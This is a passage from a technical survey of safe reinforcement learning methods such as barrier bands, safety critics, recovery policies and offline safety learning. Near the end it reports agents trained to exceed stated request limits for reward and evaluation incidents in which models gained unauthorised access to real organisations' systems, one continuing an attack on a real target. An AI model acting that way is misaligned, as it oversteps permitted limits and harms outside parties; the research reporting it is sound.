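A state is recoverable in practice only if the available backup policy can recover from it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that simulates the backup policy from the current state before choosing each action and calculates how a small change in that state would alter the simulated path. The method permits only actions that don't reduce the safety margins along the path, or the margin at its end, too quickly. The backup policy can therefore still recover safely after every permitted action, provided that it works from the states where the system starts.

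The band also has to be thick enough that the agent cannot cross it between two decisions, or the last step of the proof fails. The staying condition would not prevent such a crossing, because h may be positive in the danger beyond the band. If the agent approaches at speed v and the time between decisions is Δt, the band must be at least vΔt thick.

If the hazard also moves, v is the closing speed. Two cars approaching each other at 80 km/h each close 22.2 m in half a second, twice as much as one car approaching a wall at that speed. This problem doesn't arise in Robey and colleagues' theory, which treats time as continuous, but a computer controlling a real system makes decisions at intervals.

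*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) includes the requirement in a proof. For a system that moves in steps, the band must be at least as wide as the farthest the policy can move toward the danger in one step from any safe state.

### The space that a band costs

A thick band takes up a lot of room. Around a round obstacle with a radius of 2 m, a 1 m band makes the forbidden area 2.25 times the obstacle's area. In three dimensions, the forbidden volume is 3.4 times the obstacle's volume. A 2 m passage between two such obstacles closes. Yang and colleagues recognise this risk and want demonstrators to choose band states close to the danger, so that some path to the goal remains.

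The band wastes even more space if it ignores speed. If it is defined by distance alone, it must begin 86.1 m from the obstacle to be thick enough for the car braking from 120 km/h. At 40 km/h the car needs only 13.3 m, so the band excludes 72.8 m of road that would be safe. Making the band depend on speed solves this but requires some knowledge of how the system brakes.

Once the slope is as steep as the sample spacing permits, halving Robey and colleagues' gap requires halving the spacing. This takes about four times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

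### Bands that the learner may enter

A learner can recover some of the lost space if it is allowed to enter the band under restrictions. In POLICEd RL, the policy pushes the system back out of the band. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) trains a second network that alters the learner's actions near danger. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) applies a small penalty for entering a zone around each hazard.

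| Work | Where the band lies | What happens there | Source of information about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | around the demonstrated states | h must be negative | demonstrations and a known safe set |
| Yang and colleagues | around each obstacle | h must be negative | obstacle positions |
| Bouvier and colleagues | next to a known limit | the policy pushes the system back | a formula for the limit |
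| Grbic and Risi | learned | a second network alters the action | penalties for entering hazards |
| Iceland and colleagues | one unit around each hazard | small penalty | hazard positions and collisions |

### A band that pushes back

Bouvier and colleagues consider a single limit on a weighted sum of the state variables, such as a maximum height for a robot's hand. Their buffer is the strip just below the limit. They don't need a formula for the dynamics as long as they can test what the system does in a given state.

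The policy is a neural network that they force to be *affine* inside the strip, which means that each output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each state variable. This lets them check the whole strip by checking its corners. Suppose that some affine model of the dynamics is wrong by at most e anywhere in the strip. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At every corner, the system moves away from the limit at a speed of at least 2e.
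2. The model can be wrong by e, so according to the model, the speed at the corners is at least e.
3. The policy and the model are both affine, so the model's speed at any other point is a weighted average of its speeds at the corners. It is therefore at least e everywhere in the strip.
4. The true speed can differ from the model's by e, so it is at least zero. The system never moves closer to the limit while it is in the strip.

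The designers have to estimate e from data, and the proof holds only if their estimate is not too low. An estimate that is far too high makes the policy harder to train, because the system has to retreat faster at every corner. The number of corners in a box-shaped strip also doubles with each added state variable, reaching 1,024 with ten variables.

Some corners lie exactly on the limit, so someone has to test the system at the edge of the danger. Bouvier and colleagues did this in simulation, with an inverted pendulum and a robot arm with seven joints. On the arm, their method satisfied the constraint more reliably and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee applies to the finished policy, but the learner may violate the limit before training converges.

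This method requires each action to affect the speed of approach directly, as when a robot sets its own velocity. A brake changes the speed gradually, so a system can enter the strip too fast to stop before the limit. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) therefore extends the buffer to include speed. If the strip has width W and the highest permitted speed at its entrance is v, the highest permitted speed at a distance d from the limit is vd/W, which falls to zero at the limit.

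To meet this condition, the policy must slow the system at a rate of at least v/W times its current speed, which is a deceleration of v²/W at the entrance. A system that can brake at a maximum of a therefore needs a strip at least v²/a wide. This is twice its shortest stopping distance because the system brakes less hard as it slows, and the extra width is needed to keep the rule simple enough to check at the corners. For the braking car at 80 km/h, the strip would be 61.7 m wide instead of 30.9 m.

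Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that some violations are impossible to prevent because of inertia. A system already at the limit and still moving in that direction will cross it whatever the policy does. Their guarantee therefore covers only systems that enter the buffer below the permitted speed. They demonstrated it in simulations of a pendulum and a space shuttle landing.

### Learned instincts near a hazard

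Grbic and Risi define a *hazard neighbourhood* as the set of states from which some available sequence of actions has a nonzero chance of leading to a hazardous state. The sequence can be any length, so the definition is very broad. In their test, an agent starts at the centre of a map with four hazardous areas and can walk into any of them, so even the starting point is in the neighbourhood. A useful band would require a limit on the number of actions. If the limit were one action and irrecoverable states counted as hazards, the neighbourhood would contain the near-danger states.

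In practice, a network learns where to intervene. This *instinct network* receives the agent's position and eight distance readings. It outputs an action of its own and a value s between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent's final movement in that direction is

s × (the policy's action) + (1 − s) × (the instinct's action).

At s = 1 the policy alone controls the action, and at s = 0 the instinct alone does. An evolutionary algorithm sets the instinct network's weights over many generations. The weights then stay fixed while the policy learns to reach a new goal by trial and error.

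Grbic and Risi averaged the results of 20 repetitions. In the goal score, values closer to zero are better.

| Learner | Violations | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Random starting policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random starting policy with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |

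The instinct mainly helped the agent get close to its goals while staying safe. A policy evolved without an instinct was just as safe but did much worse at the task. When the policy was random, the instinct cut violations by more than half but left 33. This result supports a weaker claim than Grbic and Risi's statement that the instinct alone can steer a random policy away from hazards.

The figure of 0.05 also leaves out violations during evolution. Each generation had 480 candidates, and each candidate took 2,000 steps for each of four goals, for a total of 3.84 million steps per generation. Every step inside a hazard brought a penalty of 10. The instinct network learned from these penalties which areas to avoid, so the method moves the dangerous exploration to an earlier stage, which has to take place in a simulator.

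### Inflated zones around moving hazards

Iceland and colleagues study an agent that must cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. The field measures 100 by 50 units, and each sprinkler covers a sector with a radius of 10 to 20 units. The agent always moves one unit per step and can turn by up to 45 degrees. The researchers enlarge each sector by one unit on every side and call the result a *non-flight zone*.

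The margin equals the distance the agent covers in one step, so the agent could not jump over it if the sprinklers stood still. But the sprinklers turn, and if one step lasts a second, the outer edge of a 20-unit sector turning at 10 degrees per second moves about 3.5 units per step. With the agent's own movement added, the gap between them can shrink by about 4.5 units per step, far more than the margin. The agent also can't stop, so it may be unable to escape even from some states outside the zone.

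Iceland and colleagues used the zone as a training aid, not as a barrier. The agent receives a reward of −0.25 for entering the zone, −2 for a collision, which ends the run, and 25 for reaching the goal. It can therefore cut through the zone if that helps it reach the goal, which keeps narrow passages open but gives up any guarantee of safety. The agent also learns from collisions, over hundreds of millions of simulated steps.

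When the trained agent could see the whole field and the sprinklers rotated steadily, it reached its goal in 85.3 percent of 1,000 runs. A classical planner that knew the sprinklers' future positions always succeeded. When the rotation speeds varied randomly, the agent succeeded in 76.3 percent of runs. A planner that sampled possible futures for one second per decision did about as well, at 75.6 percent, but took longer paths. Iceland and colleagues did not compare the agent with a version trained without the margin, so we can't tell from these results how much the margin helped.

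## Learning the boundary where failures are affordable (from 2020)

Grbic and Risi's instinct network and Iceland and colleagues' agent both learned about danger by running into hazards in a simulator, where a collision does no damage. Other researchers have extended this idea into two phases. In the first, the learner fails in a simulator, in a controlled area or on an earlier task, and uses those failures to train a *safety critic*, a function that estimates how likely each action in each state is to lead to failure. In the second, where failures matter, the critic blocks or replaces risky actions while the learner practises a new task.

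### The critic's update rule and threshold

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, need only an indicator I(s), which is 1 in a hazardous state, such as a fall, and 0 everywhere else. After each step from state s to state s′, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) toward

I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and γ is a discount factor. The target is 1 in a hazardous state. In any other state, it is the discounted estimate for the next step. Apart from the discount and the use of a neural network, this is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk estimate.

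On the new task, the learner draws several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. In one simulated task, the shortest way to the goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and random noise disturbed every move. The learner walked around the pits at ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge at ε = 0.2.

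As in the turbine example, discounting can make an irrecoverable state look safe. If a crash is certain n steps later, the critic's estimate is γⁿ. With Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.12 for a crash six steps away but only 0.08 for one seven steps away. The critic therefore accepts an action that makes a crash certain in seven steps. At 120 km/h and 68 m from the obstacle, for example, the braking car crashes on the eighth step even under full braking, but the estimate for braking is only 0.06.

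If the training data include an untrained policy's actions, the critic will rate even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless ones often followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which its veto was already active. During the first phase, they also favour actions with an estimated risk just under the threshold, because these reveal the most about where the boundary lies.

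In the lava task, the learner fell in 1 percent of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot, which had practised walking at 0.3 m/s, fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. With the critic, a simulated hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but a learner without a critic turned the cube better.

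Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε under strong assumptions. One is that every non-hazardous state has an action leading to another non-hazardous state, which rules out irrecoverable states.

### A separate policy for recovery

Discarding risky actions helps only if the policy also proposes safe ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same kind of critic to switch between two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward. If the critic's estimate for its proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower that estimate takes over. The learner then records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had been taken, so the task policy learns what follows from its risky proposals. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed the task.

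Thananjeyan and colleagues caused the first failures on purpose. In one test, a real surgical robot had to steer around 3D-printed obstacles using camera images. To collect examples, they repeatedly guided its arm toward the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. In a simulated task where a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling others, 363 of 20,000 steps contained a violation.

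The method's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation and 3 times as high on the real robot. In the simulated block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95 percent of the remaining violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed or started too late. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had missed the danger.

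### A classifier for unsafe states on new grids

*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) applies a learned safety boundary to maps the agent has never visited. The agent first trains for 4,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid where an obstacle moves up and down. During this training, it moves randomly 60 percent of the time and is allowed to collide. The researchers label a state unsafe if a collision followed within two steps, then train a classifier on these labels. Its inputs include the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between the two. None of these depends on the size of the grid, so the classifier can be used on a larger grid.

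The agent then learns to reach a goal on three new 15-by-15 grids. Whenever the classifier flags a state, a hand-written backup policy takes over and either waits while the obstacle approaches or takes the shortest way out of its path. Entezami and colleagues tested this with Q-learning and with SARSA, a closely related algorithm. Their collision rates work out to the following average numbers of collisions in 2,000 training episodes.

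| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA alone | SARSA with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 574 | 124 | 340 | 22 |
| 2 | 296 | 64 | 202 | 18 |
| 3 | 258 | 96 | 184 | 54 |

Collisions fell by 63 to 94 percent, and the agent reached its goal more often in every case. It still collided at least 18 times per run on average.

The classifier was right about 92 percent of states, but this figure overstates how well it recognises unsafe states if most states are safe. Its F1 score, which leaves out correctly classified safe states, was 0.83 when the practice runs used Q-learning and 0.77 when they used SARSA. These scores imply one error, either a false alarm or a missed unsafe state, for every 2.4 unsafe states recognised with Q-learning and every 1.7 with SARSA. SARSA had the weaker classifier but fewer collisions, so the classifier's score alone does not predict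 how safe the learner will be.

### Learning to keep balance before exploring

A drone falls if it cuts its motors, so it can't avoid danger by doing nothing, as an agent on a grid can. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) studies two simulated systems with this problem, a drone and a cart that balances a pole. Its approach relies on the laws of motion usually being the same everywhere, so a system that has learned to keep its balance in one place can use the same skill in another.

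In the first phase, a safety policy trains in simulation, from a wide variety of starting states, to return to a set of stable states, such as those where the pole is nearly upright and still. One critic estimates how many steps the return will take. This number is finite for recoverable states and infinite for failures, but a neural network's output changes continuously, so the network can make a state look recoverable when it is not. A second critic therefore estimates how close the system will come to failure, using a version of Fisac and colleagues' reachability rule. Both critics predict a range of outcomes, and the method acts on the average of the worst tenth.

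In the second phase, the safety policy stays fixed while another policy learns to reach goals. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the return is predicted to take more than 70 steps. It hands back control once the goal policy's next action would leave a return of fewer than 30 steps.

In the worst of 12 runs, the cart made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps. The drone made 7 in a million steps in the worst of nine runs, and some runs of each system had none. The cart reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary learner, partly because some goals lay close to the ends of the track. With both thresholds at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With both at 70, it made mistakes far more often. But equal thresholds were the safest choice on the drone, so the best settings for one system may not suit another.

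The number of remaining mistakes depended heavily on the first phase. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One policy led to no mistakes, while the worst led to more than 25. In every cart failure, the safety policy had taken over, but too late. The critics typically disagreed strongly just beforehand, which suggests that the policy had little training in those states. The researchers propose using this disagreement as a trigger and training the safety policy further during the second phase.

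These totals leave out the mistakes made in the first phase, which lasted 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. The experiment shows that safety can carry over to new goals, but it doesn't test the move to a real machine, because the second phase also ran in simulation, with the same physics.

### Checking the state before the action

Doan and colleagues designed their contrastive method to address a critic that is too cautious. They start from an existing method that combines value estimates from several related tasks into a shared critic. An action that does badly in all of the tasks gets a low value, and the learner avoids any action whose value is below the average for its state. But unless all the values are equal, some action is always below average, so the learner avoids harmless actions even when no danger is nearby.

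Doan and colleagues therefore check the state first. For training, they combine violations (here, stepping into lava) and undesirable states, which are one action away from a violation, into one unsafe class. A network converts the image of each state into a point in a 50-dimensional space. For two states whose points are a distance D apart, the *contrastive loss* is:

- D² if both states are safe or both are unsafe
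- max(0, 10 − D²) if one is safe and the other unsafe

Training thus pulls states of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart until D reaches about 3.2. Another loss term ensures that a second network can reconstruct the image from the point.

While learning the task, the agent compares its current state with ten of 100 stored unsafe states. If the average distance is at least 2.5, it acts freely. If the distance is smaller, it consults the critic and replaces a below-average action with probability 0.95, so one risky proposal in 20 goes through even when both checks are right. Using the average distance also assumes that all unsafe states form one cluster, so a state close to one stored example but far from the others could pass as safe.

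The tests used lava grids with one, two or three crossings between start and goal, with three runs on each type. Without the state check, the cautious agent stayed near the start and never reached the goal. With the check, it explored much more widely and reached the goal, although rewards varied greatly between runs on the two harder grids. It entered lava more often than it did without the check, but much less often than agents with no safety mechanism. Doan and colleagues plot these violations as curves but give no totals.

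The first phase also overlapped with the test, because the critic's training tasks included two of the three types of lava grid. Only the type with three crossings was new.

### What has to match between practice and use

A critic learns the effects of actions in the practice setting. This knowledge carries over to the real setting only if the same action in the same state has a similar effect there, and if practice covered the states and actions that come up later. Srinivasan and colleagues needed the second condition for their proof but did not impose it in their experiments.

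A filter that learned the braking car's limit on a dry road fails on a wet one, but a much smaller mismatch can also be dangerous. If the real brakes achieve 7 m/s² instead of the simulator's 8, the car needs 35.3 m to stop from 80 km/h. A critic that was exact in the simulator would let the car hold its speed at 43 m from the obstacle. At the next decision, the car would be 31.9 m away, too close to avoid a crash.

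Srinivasan and colleagues tested such a change by raising the friction under their simulated robot's feet by 25 percent between the two phases, and report that the method still worked. A common precaution is to vary friction, mass and other settings during practice, in the hope that the range includes the real values. *SPiDR* (2025) adds a penalty wherever the varied simulators predict different next states, but this again misses any error that all the simulators share.

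A critic may also need retraining after the move. According to *SLowRL* (2026), which adapts simulator-trained walking robots to the real world, a critic that still reflects the simulator's physics gives misleading estimates and destabilises learning. That critic predicted reward, but a safety critic's estimates could be wrong for the same reason, and correcting them near the boundary would take real data from risky states. Another option is to transfer less from the simulator. *SLAC* (2025) argues that a simple, inaccurate simulator may be too crude for learning a whole task but still good enough for learning reusable movements, which the robot then combines in the real world.

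Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test each new policy on real data before it acts, without assuming that the simulator is accurate. The data come from an older policy known to be safe. Suppose that near an obstacle the old policy holds its speed 10 percent of the time and otherwise brakes, while the new one would hold its speed 30 percent of the time. Each recorded decision to hold speed then gets a weight of 30/10, or 3, and each decision to brake a weight of 70/90, or 0.78. They multiply the weights along each run to estimate the penalty the new policy would incur in the real setting. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence bound on this penalty is below the permitted limit.

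With a poor simulator, new policies need more real data to pass the test, but the guarantee stays the same. It covers an unlimited number of updates because the error probabilities allowed for all the tests add up to a fixed limit. In the simplest version, if the chance of ever adopting an unsafe policy must stay below α, the first test may have an error probability of up to α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12, and so on, for a total of α.

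However, the weights grow quickly. Four consecutive decisions to hold speed have a combined weight of 81, so in practice the new policy has to stay close to the old one. If the old policy never holds speed near an obstacle, its records contain no evidence about what would happen if the car did. And because the limit applies to the expected cost, a policy can pass the test and still cause occasional violations.

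### Constructed tasks for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by issuing commands to software, so a violation can be a forbidden request instead of a collision. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trains such agents on constructed tasks where crossing a limit is harmless and easy to check. In one task, the agent must complete computing jobs while sending no more than a set number of requests to an outside service. The software lets it exceed this limit, and doing so earns more reward than any permitted strategy. The instructions state the limit, and Shen confirms that every task has a permitted solution.

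Shen trained two versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. One was rewarded only for its work, and the other also lost 1 point if its run contained any violation. Obeying the rules is the best strategy only if this penalty is larger than the extra reward from breaking them. No critic can veto an action, so the model itself has to learn to respect the limit. The table shows results from 48 attempts under each condition, where 1 is the full amount of work.

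| Measure | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained with the penalty still used the extra requests when the allowance was larger, so it was not simply more timid. Training on work alone made violations almost three times as common, so practice without a penalty can teach the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. In another experiment without a penalty, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, yet after 128 updates the model broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9 percent of attempts on the request task. Adding the penalty after such training only partly reversed the effect.

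Some of the learned caution carried over to other kinds of rules. In 32 new tasks, the rules about what evidence the agent needed before publishing its work changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained on work alone. Both rates were lower, at 62.5 and 27.1 percent, in tasks where an approval message created new obligations. Shen has not tested whether the results hold for larger models.

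### When the practice setting is connected to real systems

Failures in a practice setting are harmless only if the setting is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which the setting was not isolated. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations, so the exercise caused the violations.

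Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the incidents in July. The company then saw them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Once they recognised a real target, one model stopped its attack, while another continued because it assumed the target was part of the exercise.

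Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but that the models should also behave well when isolation fails. A separate case supports the second point. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model live internet access during a test, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

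Anthropic then recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. The model that had caused it took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. This was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about their behaviour on real systems.

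## Learning from records that contain no violations (from 2023)

An organisation without a safe practice setting may still have records of past operation, such as logs from a fleet of cars or from a robot under human control. In *offline learning*, the learner trains on a fixed set of records without taking any actions, so it can't cause harm during training, but it also can't try an action to see what happens.

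Careful operators produce few violations, so a safety critic has little to learn from. If the records contain none, a critic that assigns zero risk to every action in every state, including actions that nobody took, fits them perfectly. Lim and colleagues point out that a learner can then misclassify unseen actions as safe and overestimate their value, which makes a reward-seeking policy more likely to choose them.

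Records without violations can also contain irrecoverable states. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operator intervenes and stops the recording when it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is not itself a collision, but without the intervention the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle. Suppose a test crew pulls a foam obstacle off the track whenever the braking car gets within 20 m of it at 80 km/h. The records show no collisions, but a car in the same state in front of a real wall is certain to crash.

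### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

One response is to keep the system close to what the records show. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function that is positive in familiar states and negative in unfamiliar ones. Robey and colleagues had already surrounded demonstrations with a layer of computed negative examples, but their way of finding the edge of the data doesn't scale to large data sets or work with images. Castañeda and colleagues generate the negative examples from unlikely actions:

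1. A network learns to imitate the records. For each state, it outputs a probability distribution over actions.
2. A program draws random actions in a recorded state and keeps those that the imitation network rates as very unlikely.
3. A dynamics model predicts the state that each of these actions leads to after one time step. The program labels that state unsafe.
4. The barrier network trains to be positive in the recorded states and negative in the predicted ones. It also has to meet the staying condition for every recorded action.

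Predicting only one step ahead keeps the negative examples near the records, which makes training more effective. Because step 4 uses every recorded action, the finished filter permits as many actions as the data allow. The demonstrators also don't have to be good at any particular task, unlike demonstrators whose choices are used to infer forbidden states.

Suppose every recorded driver brakes when the car is 35 m from an obstacle at 80 km/h. Holding speed is then an unlikely action, and doing so for half a second brings the car to 23.9 m from the obstacle. The program correctly labels that state unsafe, although the records contain no crash.

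Castañeda and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks using only camera images. An encoder compressed each image into a short list of numbers, which the dynamics model and barrier function took as input. In one task, the controller steered a robot straight toward its goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, it drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angle turns. At each step, the filter replaced the controller's action with the closest one that met the staying condition. The table compares this filter with one that permits only likely actions and one that permits only actions for which several dynamics models make similar predictions. Intervention is the total squared change that a filter made to the actions.

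| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in violation | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |
| Likely actions only, strictest setting | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
| Model agreement, best setting | 42.88% | 52.7 | 78.60% | 42.8 |

The filter for likely actions intervened much more and still allowed more violations. It rates each action without accounting for whether the next state leaves any good options, so it has to be very strict to prevent collisions. The models' agreement barely helped.

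The barrier function has no guarantee, because training enforces its conditions only at a finite number of points. To collect records for the room, the researchers made the robot move at random and discarded every run in which it hit the obstacle or left the room. The data therefore contain no violations, but collecting them with a real robot would have caused some. For the corridor, a person steered the car by hand so that no recorded run ended in a state from which the car was bound to hit a wall.

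### When unfamiliar and dangerous differ

A learner that judges safety by familiarity can label safe states unsafe and unsafe states safe. The driver who always slows down 60 m before an obstacle again illustrates the first error. Holding speed there is an unlikely action, so the program labels the next state unsafe, although the car could still stop in time.

The foam obstacle leads to the opposite error, a missed danger. A car that holds 80 km/h at 31.1 m is 20 m away half a second later, when the crew pulls the obstacle aside. If the records include many such runs, the state at 20 m is familiar, and training makes the barrier function positive there. Castañeda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the records contain no states from which the system is bound to fail.

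*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data (2025)* treats danger and unfamiliarity as separate problems. It describes a barrier function trained on states labeled safe or unsafe, with a term that prevents overly optimistic values in unfamiliar states. A filter using this function can avoid both unsafe and unfamiliar states, but the training data must include violations.

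### How the demonstrations shape the safe set

A safe set based on familiarity can only be as large as the data allow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied how the number and variety of demonstrations affect such a set. Their learner first trains on demonstrations, then explores within a learned safe set.

The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with camera images. In the simplest, the learner set its own velocity and had to get around a block. It needed at least 125 demonstrations to earn any reward. Moving between two chambers through a narrow passage took at least 50 demonstrations. In the third task, the learner controlled its acceleration and couldn't observe its velocity, and no number of demonstrations produced a reliable policy.

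The failures had a common cause. A learner with too few demonstrations often missed the goal when it began to explore. It then trained on these failed attempts, which shrank its safe set, so it explored less and failed again. After 50 updates, the safe set had almost vanished, and the learner stayed at its starting position because it predicted that every move would be unsafe.

Quessy and colleagues' remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, removes the latest 25 episodes from the learner's memory if their normalised return is below 0.5. This keeps the safe set open in the direction of the goal. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough for the simplest task, and 125 were enough to reach the goal in the acceleration task. Because the rule depends only on returns, it can also delete the record of a collision. Lipton and colleagues' separate danger store was meant to prevent this kind of loss.

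To study variety in demonstrations, Quessy and colleagues compared three sets of 200 for the simplest task. Half of each set reached the goal, and the other half deliberately hit the block to show the learner where the boundary was. The first set came from hand-written controllers, and the second came from an unsupervised method that learned several ways of moving. The third combined collisions from the controllers with goal-reaching runs from a trained policy.

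The learner did better at first with the hand-written demonstrations, partly because the trained policies reached the goal but had trouble stopping there. But after 50 episodes of exploration, the unsupervised demonstrations had produced a larger safe set. Variety therefore reduced needless exclusions but slowed early learning. The unsupervised method also used 4 million practice steps, with a penalty for hitting the block, so it suits a simulator better than a real robot.

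### Writing a cost function from a description of the danger

A learner whose records contain no violations can generate some if it has another source of information about what counts as a violation. Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, gets this information from a written description, which a large language model turns into a *cost function*, a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The model is instructed to make the function more cautious than the rule, so that it also returns 1 for states close to a violation.

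In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 m from hazards and avoid touching pillars. It senses both with a simulated radar. PROCO requires the cost function to reject between 10 and 30 percent of the recorded safe states. If the share is outside this range, the language model receives that percentage and writes a new function.

| Attempt | Rejects hazards within | Rejects pillars within | Share of safe states rejected |
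|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

The final function puts a 0.15 m buffer around each hazard. Like Yang and colleagues' band, the buffer depends only on distance, not speed. Xue and colleagues also chose the target range themselves. If the records stayed far from any danger, a function that met the target would still reject at least a tenth of them.

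The function must also recognise all 100 unsafe examples that Xue and colleagues keep for this check, so their experiments did use a few violations. In a walking task with a speed limit of about 2.34, a function with a 5 percent margin missed two of the examples because the observation includes the robot's speed only at the end of each step. The language model then widened the margin to 10 percent and later to 15.

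### Finding irrecoverable states in the records

PROCO next trains a group of dynamics models on the records and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it adds random noise to the current policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. If any of the five models predicts a state that the cost function marks as unsafe, the step counts as a violation. PROCO stores only these violating steps. It also applies the cost function to the recorded states.

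The foam-obstacle records show why the extra caution helps. Suppose the cost function rejects everything within 12 m of the obstacle. From the recorded state at 20 m and 80 km/h, the car will be at 8.9 m after half a second if it holds speed, or 9.9 m if it brakes. Both positions are inside the buffer zone, so the learner can conclude from one-step predictions that the state at 20 m is irrecoverable. If the cost function marked only contact, the learner would have to predict three steps ahead. By applying the reachability rule backward along the recorded run, the learner also finds that holding speed at 31.1 m is a mistake.

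Longer predictions made the method less safe. The average cost, where 1 is the permitted limit, was 0.60 with one-step predictions, 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. The increase came from the navigation tasks, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Longer predictions did not cause a similar increase on tasks with accurate models.

To recognise irrecoverable states, the learner has to estimate the outcome of the best action, but the records show only the actions that people took. *V-OCBF (2025)* points out that averaging over these actions gives an overly conservative safe set. If nine of ten recorded cars hold their speed at 35 m and one brakes, the average outcome is bad even though braking works. V-OCBF uses *expectile regression*, a weighted average that can give most of the weight to the best recorded outcomes. This lets the learner estimate the value of good actions without guessing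 about unrecorded ones. PROCO uses the same technique.

### What PROCO adds to earlier methods

PROCO supplies safety estimates to an existing offline method, such as FISOR, which then learns the policy. FISOR divides states into *feasible* ones, from which some policy can avoid harm, and *infeasible* ones. Its policy maximises reward in feasible states and minimises violations in infeasible ones. FISOR normally relies on many recorded violations to tell the two apart.

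Xue and colleagues tested learning without recorded violations in Ant Circle, where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward by following a circle but must not cross a boundary on either side. After training only on safe records, FISOR could not separate feasible states from infeasible ones. Its policy left the area the records covered in pursuit of reward and often crossed the boundary. With PROCO, the learner classified recorded states near the boundary as infeasible and had no violations. It performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained on many recorded violations.

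PROCO was also tested on 17 other simulated tasks. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded run and 1 matches the best. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1, which still allows a total cost of 10 per episode.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the records | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
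| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

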